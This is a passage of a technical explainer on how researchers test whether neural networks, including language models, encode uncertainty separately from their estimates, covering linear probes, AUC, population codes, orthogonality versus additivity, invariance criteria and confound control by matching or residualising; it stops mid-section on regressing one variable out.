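# Testing whether a neural network encodes uncertainty separately from its estimate: cross-condition decoding and subspace overlap

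## Estimates, uncertainty and the probes that read them

Two weather forecasts put tomorrow's temperature at 15 °C, one with a standard deviation of 1 degree and the other with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. A temperature of 18 °C would be surprising under the first forecast but unremarkable under the second. The forecasts have the same *estimate*, the single value given as the best guess, but differ in *uncertainty*, the spread of belief around that value. *Precision* is the inverse of uncertainty, usually one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so it is 1 for the first forecast and 1/4 for the second.

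A neural network that produces forecasts must compute an estimate in its internal activity. That activity may also encode how uncertain the estimate is, even when the network isn't asked to report it. Researchers in neuroscience and machine learning want to know whether a network encodes the two separately, so that an observer could read or change one independently of the other.

*Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) points out that uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs, not of the world, which makes it hard to measure. A thermometer can check a forecast temperature, but no instrument outside the forecaster can measure how unsure the forecast was. Researchers therefore use summaries and proxies. Standard deviation works for numerical estimates. Entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, also works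 for answers that have no numerical order, but it ignores distance, so a forecast split evenly between 14 °C and 16 °C has the same entropy as one split evenly between 0 °C and 30 °C. For language models that answer questions, the proxy is often just whether the answer was right.

### Linear probes

As a neural network processes an input, each of its units takes a numerical value. Together these values form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per unit. In Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, each layer produces 4,096 values for every token (a word or piece of a word). Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave this model series of numbers to continue and recorded its last eight layers at the end of each series, which gave 32,768 values per series. They also sampled 100 continuations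 of each series to measure the centre and spread of the model's predictions. They could predict both the centre and the spread from the recorded values alone, before the model had written a digit.

The tool for such predictions is a *probe*, a simple model that someone trains to read a variable from a network's activity. Piskorz and colleagues used small neural networks as probes. Most of the tests in this field use linear ones, which compute a weighted sum:

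output = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the activity values, the w's are weights set by training, and b is a constant. With activity (2, 0.5, 1), weights (0.5, −1, 2) and b = −1, the output is 1 − 0.5 + 2 − 1 = 1.5. The weights define a direction in activity space, and the output measures how far the activity lies along it. For yes-or-no labels, such as "wide spread" against "narrow spread", a logistic function converts the output to a number between 0 and 1. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses probes of this kind to find errors in a language model's reasoning. It gives the usual reason for keeping them linear, which is that a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two classes of activity. A more flexible probe might compute the variable from information that the network never combined.

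A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit almost any labelling of 4,097 examples perfectly, even if the labels come from coin tosses. Its score on its training examples therefore means very little, so researchers score it on *held-out* data, examples that played no part in training. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted their models on 99,842 multiple-choice questions and kept about 14,000 others for evaluation. Where data are scarcer, researchers can use five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the examples into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. If a model attempts each maths problem several times, all attempts at one problem should fall on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the problem.

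The usual score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). It equals the probability that the probe gives a random positive case a higher output than a random negative case, with ties counting half. Suppose three wide-spread forecasts, the positive cases, get outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two narrow-spread ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The wide-spread forecast has the higher output in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. The AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so halving every output would leave it unchanged. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that a case with an output of 0.8 has an 80 percent chance of being positive.

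### Shared and separate codes

There are two main ideas about where a network could keep its uncertainty. The older one is that the same activity carries both the estimate and its uncertainty. Neuroscientists call this a *probabilistic population code*. *How the brain might work* (Pitkow and Angelaki, 2017) describes a simple case in which the pattern of firing across a population of neurons gives the best estimate, and the total number of spikes (the electrical pulses that neurons send) can reflect confidence.

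The arithmetic behind this is short. Imagine a row of neurons that respond to temperature, with preferred values 4 degrees apart: 7, 11, 15, 19, 23 and so on. Each fires most at its preferred temperature and less to either side, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Assume that the neurons fire independently with Poisson randomness, the standard model for counts of random events, and that no temperature is more likely than another beforehand. By Bayes' rule, each spike multiplies the belief about temperature by the bell curve of the neuron that sent it. (Silent neurons drop out, because evenly spaced neurons have nearly the same total expected firing at every temperature.) A product of n such bell curves is again a bell curve, centred on the average of their centres, with 1/n of their variance. So

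estimate = Σ rᵢsᵢ / Σ rᵢ  and  variance = 16 / Σ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the spike count of neuron i and sᵢ its preferred temperature. Counts of 4, 8 and 4 from the neurons at 11, 15 and 19 give an estimate of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 1. Counts of 1, 2 and 1 give 15 °C again, with a standard deviation of 2. Those are the two forecasts from the beginning, and only the strength of the response distinguishes them.

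A linear probe can read out precision here by giving every neuron a weight of 1/16. No linear probe can read out the estimate at every response strength, because the estimate is a ratio and the probe computes a weighted sum. The natural attempt is to weight each neuron by its preferred temperature minus 15 °C. Counts of 2, 8 and 6 and counts of 0, 3 and 1 both correspond to 16 °C, but this probe returns 16 for the first and 4 for the second. Its output is the estimate minus 15 °C, multiplied by the total count, so it depends on precision as well as the estimate.

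The other idea gives uncertainty a direction of its own. In the cleanest version,

activity = baseline + estimate × u + uncertainty × v

where u and v are fixed *coding directions*, the directions along which activity moves when the estimate or the uncertainty changes. A one-degree change in the estimate now moves the activity by the same step whatever the spread.

Language models contain something close to this. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the final layer of several models. A language model ends with a matrix that turns its activity into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In GPT-2 Small, that activity has 768 dimensions, and the matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen of them. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those dimensions. Just before the matrix, a normalisation step rescales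 the whole vector to a standard size, so extra activity in the low-weight dimensions shrinks every other component, and the token scores shrink too. For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to about 51, 31 and 19 percent, which flattens the distribution but leaves the same token most likely. This mechanism combines the two ideas, since the signal has its own directions and takes effect by reducing the strength of everything else, rather as a lower spike count does in the population code.

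*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty directions by finding which directions inside the model promote words for doubt and which promote words for certainty, then taking the difference. Pushing activity along the resulting directions made models hesitate even on simple questions. This is evidence that the directions affect behaviour, but it does not show how much information about the answer they also carry.

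Another possibility is a sampling code, in which activity moves among plausible values and its variability over time or across neurons reflects their spread. Uncertainty could also be encoded in a different brain region from the estimate, and Walker and colleagues note that whether a study would detect this depends partly on its method. Studies that assume a joint code examine only the regions that encode the estimate, and they more often report uncertainty in sensory areas, while studies that search for any activity that varies with uncertainty more often find it in areas further from the senses.

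### Monitors and interventions

Suppose a company sells a linear probe as an uncertainty monitor: when the output is high, a person should check the answer. In the clean separate code, a probe with weights w returns

w·a = w·baseline + estimate × (w·u) + uncertainty × (w·v)

where the dot stands for the weighted sum. The monitor responds to uncertainty alone only if w·u is zero. Nothing in ordinary training enforces that. Training finds weights that predict the labels, and if high estimates tend to go with wide spreads in the training data, some weight along u improves the predictions. The monitor then raises alarms about high estimates. It is least reliable in the cases that a buyer would most want it for, such as an ordinary-looking estimate with an unusually wide spread behind it.

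The same term, q·v, also affects interventions. To make a model more cautious, an engineer might add a multiple k of v to its activity. If a later stage reads the estimate with weights q, its reading shifts by k(q·v), so the model's answer may change as well as its caution.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports a similar problem with a slightly different pair of variables. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly, and another predicted the confidence the model would state in words. The probes' weights were nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). But the activity behind the probes came from separate prompts, one that asked only for an answer and one that asked only for a confidence rating. When a single prompt asked for both, directions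 for confidence and accuracy computed by another method opposed each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Steering stated confidence during that joint task reduced the model's accuracy, and stronger steering reduced it more, even though the first pair of probes might have suggested that confidence could be adjusted without affecting accuracy. Miao and Ungar ended up steering confidence in a separate run, after the model had finished solving the problem.

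### High scores without uncertainty

A probe meant to monitor uncertainty can score well on held-out data even if it detects only the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hot days are hard to forecast, so that 80% of wide-spread forecasts are for more than 20 °C and 80% of narrow-spread forecasts are for less. A probe that detects only whether the estimate is above 20 °C will rank a random pair of one wide-spread and one narrow-spread forecast correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and tie with probability 0.32. Its AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80.

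New forecasts from the same climate have the same imbalance, so the held-out AUC is also 0.80. Held-out testing can show that a probe has memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a regularity the test data share. The best AUC that Dakhmouche and colleagues report on multiple-choice questions is between 0.77 and 0.83, depending on the language model. This isn't a flaw in their method, which aims to predict whether answers are correct, but very different representations inside the network could produce scores of that size.

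Piskorz and colleagues faced a version of this problem, because forecasts in the thousands scatter more, in absolute terms, than forecasts near 1. A probe that reads only the size of the estimate would therefore predict raw spread quite well. They divided each spread by the median forecast, which removes the crude effect of scale but introduces a subtler dependence, because the estimate is now the denominator of the label. If every series had the same raw spread, the ratio would be a function of the estimate alone. Their result is good evidence that the model's activity contains the relative spread, but it doesn't show whether the model encodes the spread separately from the estimate.

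Like the estimate, the length of an answer can stand in for uncertainty. Wrong answers from language models tend to be longer than right ones, and Braun and colleagues warn that many uncertainty scores depend on length. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested how much a probe adds to such surface clues. Their confidence probe, a small non-linear network, reached an AUC of 0.81 at predicting whether a chain of reasoning would end in a correct answer. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, including the number and length of sentences, reached 0.77 to 0.78. The gap is probably real, but it is smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had decided in advance to count as use of internal activity.

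A probe trained on labels such as "noisy condition" may also learn to detect the condition and miss how unsure the system was on a given trial. A similar gap appears in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* (Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget, 2021), which simulates how a barn owl locates a sound from the delay between its two ears at different noise levels. Several simple features of the simulated neurons, such as how sharply each responded to its preferred delay, followed the *average* uncertainty at each noise level. None gave an accurate figure for a single trial, though the activity of the whole population did.

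A common safeguard is to test a probe on a different kind of data. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty probes across seven question-answering datasets. Performance dropped clearly when a probe was tested on a dataset it had not trained on, and dropped further when the type of question changed. They conclude that strong performance on familiar data is not sufficient evidence that a probe is useful. However, a new dataset changes many things at once, so the drop does not show what the probe had been relying on. In the weather example, a narrower check would be enough, using only forecasts that say 25 °C. The probe that reads only the estimate gives the same output for all of them, so its AUC falls to 0.5.

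## What it means for two codes to be independent

Suppose a probe passes that check, and still separates wide forecasts from narrow ones when every forecast says 25 °C. The network's activity then contains information about uncertainty that the estimate can't account for. It is tempting to add that the network encodes the two independently, but researchers use that word for at least five different claims:

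- The variables are statistically independent in the data, so that knowing a forecast's estimate tells you nothing about its spread.
- Their coding directions are orthogonal, which means at right angles in activity space.
- Their effects on activity are additive. A wider spread changes the activity in the same way whatever the estimate.
- A readout of one variable is invariant to the other, so its output stays the same when only the other variable changes.
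- The variables are functionally independent. Changing the uncertainty inside the network leaves intact whatever the network does with the estimate, and vice versa.

Statistical independence is a property of the forecasts, and even an ideal forecaster's estimate and precision can depend on each other. The other claims are about the network, and most of them can be true even if the others are not.

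### A model with an interaction

One model is enough to tell most of these claims apart:

activity = baseline + m·a + s·b + m·s·c + noise

Here m is the estimate and s is the uncertainty, each measured relative to a reference point, such as 15 °C for the estimate and a standard deviation of 1 degree for the uncertainty. The vectors a, b and c have one entry per unit of the network, and a and b replace u and v from the clean separate code. The new term, m·s·c, is the *interaction*, the part of the activity that depends on the combination of estimate and uncertainty, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The noise varies from trial to trial and averages zero.

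If s rises by one while m stays fixed, the term s·b grows by b and the term m·s·c grows by m·c, so the uncertainty direction at level m is b + m·c. Similarly, the estimate direction at level s is a + s·c. Additivity means that c is zero, so each variable has the same direction at every level of the other. Orthogonality means that a·b = 0, which neither implies additivity nor follows from it.

A code can be additive without being orthogonal. Suppose a network has two units. Each extra degree in the estimate raises the first unit by 1, and each extra degree of spread raises both units by 1. Then a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and the angle between a and b is 45 degrees. The estimate and the uncertainty can still be read separately, because the second unit gives the spread and the first minus the second gives the estimate.

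The population code is an example of the opposite mismatch. Suppose that three neurons, with preferred temperatures of 11, 15 and 19 °C, produce these average spike counts, which give the right estimates and spreads under the formulas for that code:

| | Estimate 15 °C | Estimate 16 °C | Change per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 4, 8, 4 | 2, 8, 6 | −2, 0, 2 |
| Standard deviation 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.5, 2, 1.5 | −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
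| Change with spread | −3, −6, −3 | −1.5, −6, −4.5 | |

With 15 °C and a standard deviation of 1 as the reference point, a = (−2, 0, 2) and b = (−3, −6, −3). Their dot product is 6 + 0 − 6 = 0, so the directions are orthogonal. But the effect of spread differs between the two temperatures, and the difference is the interaction, c = (1.5, 0, −1.5). Doubling the spread cuts every count to a quarter, so it also cuts the effect of a one-degree change to a quarter. The interaction is therefore a multiple of a, and greater uncertainty shrinks the effect of the estimate without changing its direction.

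The right angle in this example depends on the reference point. At 16 °C the uncertainty direction is b + c, which makes an angle of about 106 degrees with a. Whenever c is not zero, the angle between estimate and uncertainty can change with the level, so a reported angle is hard to interpret unless the researchers also give the levels at which they measured it. Moving the reference point doesn't change c, but changing the scale of the activity can remove it. Taking logarithms of these spike counts removes it, because doubling the spread divides every count by four at both temperatures. This doesn't help a linear probe that reads the raw counts.

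Another weakness of angles is that only rigid transformations, such as rotations, preserve a right angle, as Soto, Vucovich and Ashby (2018) point out in *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations*. They were writing about brain imaging, where the scanner's signal is an unknown transformation of neural activity, but the point also applies to artificial networks. Doubling one unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can change the angle between two directions. For example, a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling the first unit turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are only 53 degrees apart. Additivity is preserved, because a zero interaction is still zero after a linear transformation.

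### Interactions in recorded neurons

Neurons in the brain show both additive effects and interactions. *Multiplicative and additive modulation of neuronal tuning with population activity affects encoded information* (2017) compares neurons' responses to differently oriented stimuli at high and low population activity. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a line that predicted its average responses at high activity from those at low activity. The slope measures how much the responses scale (an interaction), and the intercept measures how much they shift (an additive effect). The neurons formed a continuum, and those with more of one effect tended to have less of the other.

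Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, fitted a model of nearly the same form as the one above. They analysed 929 neurons from five brain regions in macaques that chose between two gambles, one shown on the left of a screen and one on the right. For each neuron, they compared a model that had separate terms for an offer's value and its side to one that also had an interaction term. The interaction model fit best for 10 to 19 percent of neurons, depending on the region. They also compared the direction that carried value for left offers with the one for right offers. In every region the two directions were less alike than noise alone would make them, but in four of the five they were positively correlated while the offer was on the screen.

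"Orthogonal" can refer to two different comparisons. Johnston and colleagues compare the directions for the *same* variable under two conditions, which are b + m₁·c and b + m₂·c in the notation above. Orthogonality between those directions would be a sign of strong interaction. When people call two codes separate, they usually mean that a and b, the directions of two *different* variables, are orthogonal.

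Interactions between the estimate and the spread can be useful, for example when a network holds two forecasts at once and its activity is the sum of what each would produce alone. Suppose one pair of forecasts is 15 °C with a spread of 1 and 25 °C with a spread of 2, and another is 15 °C with a spread of 2 and 25 °C with a spread of 1. If m and s are the raw estimate and spread, an additive code produces the same activity for both pairs, because the estimates add up to 40 and the spreads to 3. The activity then doesn't show which forecast is more uncertain. An interaction term, m × s, separates the pairs, because it adds up to 15×1 + 25×2 = 65 for the first and 15×2 + 25×1 = 55 for the second. Johnston and colleagues make this argument about value and position, and call the problem *binding*.

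However, an interaction makes a readout learned under one condition transfer less well to another. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2022), an earlier preprint on the same theory, represents the additive part of the code as a rectangle, with value along one side, and the interaction as displacements of its corners. A readout applied to a new condition makes fewer errors when the value side is longer and more when the displacements are larger. A network that handles only one forecast at a time would have less to gain from an interaction, at least in this respect.

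### Reading one variable without the other

The interaction adds a term to the output of a linear uncertainty monitor with weights w, which now averages

w·baseline + m(w·a) + s(w·b) + m·s(w·c)

A linear readout with weights w tracks uncertainty and ignores the estimate if w·a and w·c are both zero and w·b is not. Such weights exist unless b is a linear combination of a and c. The two codes need not be orthogonal or additive.

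In the population code, a linear probe can read the precision but not the estimate, because of the interaction. To read the estimate regardless of uncertainty, the probe's weights would have to cancel b and c but keep a, which is impossible when c is a multiple of a.

Soto and colleagues define this kind of invariance strictly. One variable has *decoding separability* from another if the whole distribution of its decoded values stays the same when the other variable changes. For uncertainty, this means

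p(decoded s | s, m₁) = p(decoded s | s, m₂) = …

at every level of s. Equal averages are not enough. If a probe's output for wide forecasts averages 2 on both cold and hot days but scatters twice as much on hot days, decoding separability fails.

They contrast this with *encoding separability*, in which the distribution of the activity itself stays the same. Encoding separability guarantees decoding separability, because a fixed readout of identically distributed activity gives identically distributed outputs. If the outputs change with the estimate, the activity must therefore change too. But decoding separability does not guarantee encoding separability. Suppose that changing the estimate, with uncertainty fixed, shifts the average activity by a vector δ. The average output of a linear readout with weights w then shifts by w·δ, which is zero for every w at right angles to δ. A network with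 thousands of units has infinitely many such w, so an unchanged output does not show that the activity is unchanged.

This also means a layer that carries both variables can't have encoding separability, because its activity must change when the estimate changes, even in a clean additive code. For most layers of a neural network, it is more useful to test whether a particular readout is invariant.

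Researchers often use a weaker test, in which they train a classifier at one level of the other variable and check that its accuracy is above chance at the remaining levels. If a code has decoding separability, an above-chance classifier will pass, but many codes without it pass too. For example, a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time on cold days and 60 percent on hot days would pass.

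Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests of invariant and configural neural representation*, tried this test on the primary visual cortex, which earlier research had established does not encode position or orientation invariantly. They scanned people who were looking at striped patches with different positions and orientations, then trained linear classifiers to tell two positions apart at one orientation and tested them at others. The classifiers transferred well, which would usually be taken as strong evidence that the code for position tolerates changes in orientation, even though it does not.

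The proposed remedy combines two tests. Above-chance transfer counts against a code that changes completely with the other variable, and a change in the classifier's accuracy or outputs counts against a fully invariant one. If transfer succeeds and the outputs show no significant change, the code is likely tolerant or invariant. If transfer succeeds but the outputs change, the result is inconclusive. Brain scans are especially prone to false positives because each measurement pools many neurons and can hide differences between them. Recording every unit of an artificial network avoids that problem, but above-chance transfer still excludes only the most extreme kind of dependence.

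### Four criteria for a representation

A review by Walker and colleagues lists four criteria that neuroscientists apply, often implicitly, when they claim that some activity represents a variable: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) express these criteria in terms of information theory in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. In the table, r is the activity, x is the variable of interest (here uncertainty) and y is another variable (here the estimate). H(x) is the entropy of x, and the *mutual information* I(x; r) is the average amount by which knowing r reduces that entropy. A vertical bar means "given".

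| Criterion | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | r carries information about x | I(x; r) / H(x) |
| Specificity | x accounts for most of the variation in r | I(x; r) / H(r) |
| Conditional sensitivity | r carries information about x even when y is fixed | I(x; r \| y) / H(x \| y) |
| Invariance | r does not depend on y when x is fixed | 1 − I(y; r \| x) / H(r \| x) |
| Functionality | later processing uses the information in r | needs causal evidence |

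All the measures run from 0 to 1. The table has five rows because the two papers define "specificity" differently. In the earlier paper, activity is specific to uncertainty if it still varies with uncertainty when the confounding variable is fixed. Pohl and colleagues call this conditional sensitivity, a less confusing name, and use "specificity" for the share of the activity's variation that uncertainty explains.

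The invented climate from earlier, with its 80–20 split at 20 °C, shows how the measures differ if half of its forecasts have a wide spread. Compare a unit that switches on whenever the estimate is above 20 °C with a unit that switches on for wide forecasts but gets a random 10 percent of cases wrong. If y is simply whether the estimate is above 20 °C, the results are:

| | Estimate detector | Uncertainty detector |
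|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to uncertainty | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Conditional sensitivity to uncertainty | 0 | 0.50 |
| Invariance to the estimate | 0 | 1 |

The uncertainty detector is on for 74 percent of the hot forecasts and only 26 percent of the cold ones, yet it is perfectly invariant to temperature. The correlation arises entirely because hot forecasts tend to be more uncertain in this climate, and it disappears among forecasts with the same spread. This is why we have to distinguish statistical independence in the data from independence in the code.

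An invariance of 1 is the same condition as encoding separability, so a layer that carries both variables can't achieve it. If r is instead the output of a readout, an invariance of 1 is equivalent to decoding separability. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, single neurons in the primary visual cortex respond differently to the same orientation when the contrast changes, but a decoder can read orientation from the whole population at any contrast.

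Conditional sensitivity measures how much information is present at each level of the other variable, but not whether a single readout could extract it at all levels. For example, a unit might be more active for wide forecasts than for narrow ones on cold days, and less active for wide forecasts on hot days. If it distinguishes wide from narrow perfectly on both kinds of day, its conditional sensitivity is 1, yet a probe trained on cold days would rank the hot days exactly backwards, with an AUC of 0. Cross-condition decoding is designed to expose such reversals by training a probe at some levels of the other variable and testing it at levels left out of training.

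Probes also cannot easily show that information is absent. As Pohl and colleagues explain, a decoding model gives only a lower bound on the information in the activity, because the model may be too simple or the data too few. For example, if a monitor's output rises on both very cold and very hot days, its correlation with temperature could be zero even though it depends heavily on temperature. Failing to find the estimate in an uncertainty readout is therefore weak evidence that the readout is invariant to the estimate, unless the test would have detected this kind of dependence.

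### What the network uses

Functionality is a causal criterion, and the one closest to the claim that changing one variable leaves the other's function intact. The most convincing evidence for it comes from interventions. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrically stimulating neurons that prefer one direction of motion biased a monkey's reports towards that direction. Observation can also offer clues. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, calls behaviour *functionally invariant* if, once the activity is known, also knowing the external variable does not help predict the behaviour. This suggests that the behaviour gets its information through the recorded activity, although a third, unrecorded signal could still be responsible.

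An invariant probe does not guarantee functional independence, because the network's later layers may use the activity differently from the probe. In the two-unit code, with a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), a researcher can read the estimate as the first unit minus the second. Suppose that the network's next layer uses only the first unit. Adding b to the activity to make the network less certain then leaves the probe's estimate unchanged, but raises the estimate that the next layer receives by one degree.

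An interaction makes interventions even harder, because increasing the spread by one degree requires adding b + m·c, which depends on the current estimate. Always adding b makes the right change only at the reference point. Elsewhere, it may push the network into a state that no forecast would produce.

The common tests can now be matched to the claims they address:

| Test | Claim it addresses |
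|---|---|
| Scoring a probe on held-out data with all levels mixed | Sensitivity |
| Scoring a probe for one variable at a single level of the other | Conditional sensitivity |
| Cross-condition decoding | Whether a readout keeps working when the other variable changes, which is part of invariance |
| Cross-variable decoding (training a probe on one variable's labels and scoring it against the other's) | Whether a readout also follows the other variable, which would violate invariance |
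| Comparing distributions of decoded values across levels | Invariance of a readout |
| Comparing one variable's coding direction across levels of the other | Additivity |
| Measuring angles between the directions or subspaces of the two variables | Orthogonality |
| Changing the activity and observing the effects | Functionality |

Orthogonality by itself matches none of the four criteria. It matters for invariance when a probe's weights lie along its own variable's coding direction, because in an additive code such a probe ignores the other variable exactly when a·b = 0. Cross-variable decoding is informative only if the two variables are statistically independent in the test data. Without that independence, even a perfectly invariant probe can predict the other variable better than chance, as the uncertainty detector above would for hot and cold days.

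Few studies test all of these criteria. Walker and colleagues found that studies assuming a joint code for a variable and its uncertainty rarely test invariance, although some provide strong evidence of functionality. They describe one exception, which used the variability of neurons' membrane potentials as a measure of uncertainty about an image. That variability changed slightly with the orientation of the image's stripes even when contrast was fixed.

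## Data in which estimate and uncertainty vary separately

All of these tests need data in which the uncertainty can change while the estimate stays the same. Such data can be hard to find, because the two are often correlated in the subject matter itself.

When an outcome is yes or no, the estimate completely determines the uncertainty. If rain tomorrow counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the forecast probability of rain is p, then the expected outcome is p and its variance is p(1 − p). Experiments on reward often have this structure. In *Differential coding of uncertain reward in rat insular and orbitofrontal cortex*, sounds signaled to rats that water would arrive with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. The standard deviation of the outcome at those levels was 0, 0.433, 0.5, 0.433 and 0.

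The estimate and its uncertainty can also be linked more loosely. Large quantities usually have wider spreads than small ones, which matters for data like the real-world series that Piskorz and colleagues used, where the model's forecasts ranged from about a thousandth to ten trillion. On a bounded scale, the largest possible spread shrinks as the mean approaches either end. *Under my umbrella*, a paper on rating scales, points out that the standard deviation of ratings from 1 to 7 can't exceed 3. It reaches 3 only if half the ratings are 1 and half are 7, which puts the mean at 4. For a given mean, the largest possible variance on a scale from L to H is (H − mean)(mean − L), so ratings with a mean of 6 can have a standard deviation of at most √5, or about 2.2.

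### The yes/no case

Suppose a researcher labels a forecast "uncertain" if its variance is above 0.2, and trains a probe only on forecasts with p below 0.5.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Uncertain? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A probe that outputs p ranks the four training forecasts perfectly by uncertainty, because variance rises with p below 0.5. Above 0.5, variance falls as p rises, so the same probe ranks both certain forecasts above both uncertain ones. Its AUC is 1 below 0.5, 0 above it and 0.5 over all eight forecasts. The network need not encode anything except p to produce this reversal, so the reversal alone does not show how the network encodes uncertainty.

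Training on the whole range rules out this probe but doesn't solve the problem. A unit could be most active at p = 0.5 and less active on either side, like the temperature-tuned neurons of the population code. A linear probe that reads only this unit would rank all eight forecasts correctly, even though the unit's activity depends only on p. The conditional sensitivity from the previous section is undefined here because fixing p also fixes the uncertainty, so the formula becomes 0/0.

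Redefining one of the variables allows the estimate and uncertainty to vary separately. If the estimate is the favoured answer, "rain" or "no rain", then 0.4 and 0.6 give different answers with equal uncertainty. This allows a crossed comparison, but the unit tuned to 0.5 would still pass it. Uncertainty *about* p is a better choice, because it also depends on the amount of evidence. Seven rainy days out of 10 and 70 out of 100 both suggest a probability of 0.7, but the standard errors are about 0.14 and 0.05. A third option is to vary the size of the outcome. *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes* describes an experiment that cued the probability and magnitude of a reward separately, so that the variance could differ at a single probability. More generally, an even chance of m − s or m + s has mean m and standard deviation s, and an experimenter can choose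 m and s independently.

### Crossing and matching

Predicting the uncertainty labels from the estimate alone shows how strongly the two are related, and is worth doing before trying to separate them. In the invented climate with the 80–20 split, this gives an AUC of 0.80, and a probe on the network's activity must be compared with that baseline. Adding the estimate to the probe as an extra input does not control for the estimate, because the score then measures how well the estimate and the activity together predict the labels.

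The cleanest remedy is to build inputs so that every estimate occurs equally often with every uncertainty. Even when one variable is a function of the other, a design can remove the correlation between them. Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, showed people a new array of orange and blue dots every 150 milliseconds and asked them to keep track of the proportion p of one colour. In half the trials, p alternated between values below and above 0.5, so it had a 300-millisecond rhythm while the uncertainty, p(1 − p), had none. In the other half, p alternated between extreme values (0.1–0.3 or 0.7–0.9) and middle values (0.3–0.7), so only p(1 − p) had the rhythm. The participants' brain activity followed both rhythms. However, neurons tuned to proportions near one half could produce the second, so the result doesn't establish that uncertainty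 is encoded separately from p.

Crossing estimate and uncertainty has drawbacks. A network that learned from data in which large values always have wide spreads may never have encountered a large value with a narrow spread, and its response to one may be a poor guide to how it normally operates. The choice of levels can also favour one conclusion. *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons* reports that mostly separate groups of neurons encoded value and risk, but adds that the experimental design made separate coding more likely to appear and that other designs might be better at detecting interactions.

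Often the data already exist, and a researcher can only select from them or reweight them. Suppose 1,000 forecasts from the 80–20 climate include 400 wide and 100 narrow ones above 20 °C, and 100 wide and 400 narrow ones below it. *Matching* keeps 100 of each kind and discards the other 600. *Reweighting* keeps all 1,000 but gives each forecast in the two larger groups a quarter of the weight, which is about as precise as using 640 equally weighted forecasts, by the formula (Σw)²/Σw², where the w's are the weights. With either method, a probe that detects only whether the estimate is above 20 °C drops to an AUC of 0.5 for telling wide forecasts from narrow ones. But if forecasts of 35 °C are wider than forecasts of 21 °C, estimate and width are still correlated within the hot group.

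Matching can also inflate a score. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans and tried to exclude the influence of brain size. Brain size was the *confound*, a variable that is related to the label and also affects the data. Matching on it removed 40 to 46 percent of the people, and many scores rose when they should have fallen. In a simulation chosen to show the most extreme effect, matching raised the score from 0.589 to 0.801. The original classifier had misclassified 75 percent of the discarded cases but only 20 percent of those that remained.

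This inflation was worst when the confound had little effect on the data. To see why, suppose a feature is unrelated to the confound overall, but both tend to be high in one class. Within that class, cases with a high confound value must then tend to have a low feature value. Matching mainly discards cases whose confound value is typical of their class, and their feature values tend to be untypical, which makes them hard to classify. Snoek and colleagues think matching before data collection is also at risk. That seems right for recruiting people, whose characteristics a researcher can't set, but less so for inputs that a researcher constructs.

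Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, match only the test set. Their algorithm repeatedly removes cases with overly common combinations of label and confound until the two are nearly independent. The remaining cases form the test set, and all the others are used for training. If label and confound are too strongly related, every run selects nearly the same test cases, so repeating the test adds little information. They recommend checking how much the test sets overlap.

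### Regressing one variable out

*Residualising*, or regressing out, keeps every case and changes the activity instead. For each unit, the researcher fits a line that predicts its activity from the estimate, then subtracts the prediction:

corrected activity = activity − (intercept + slope × estimate)

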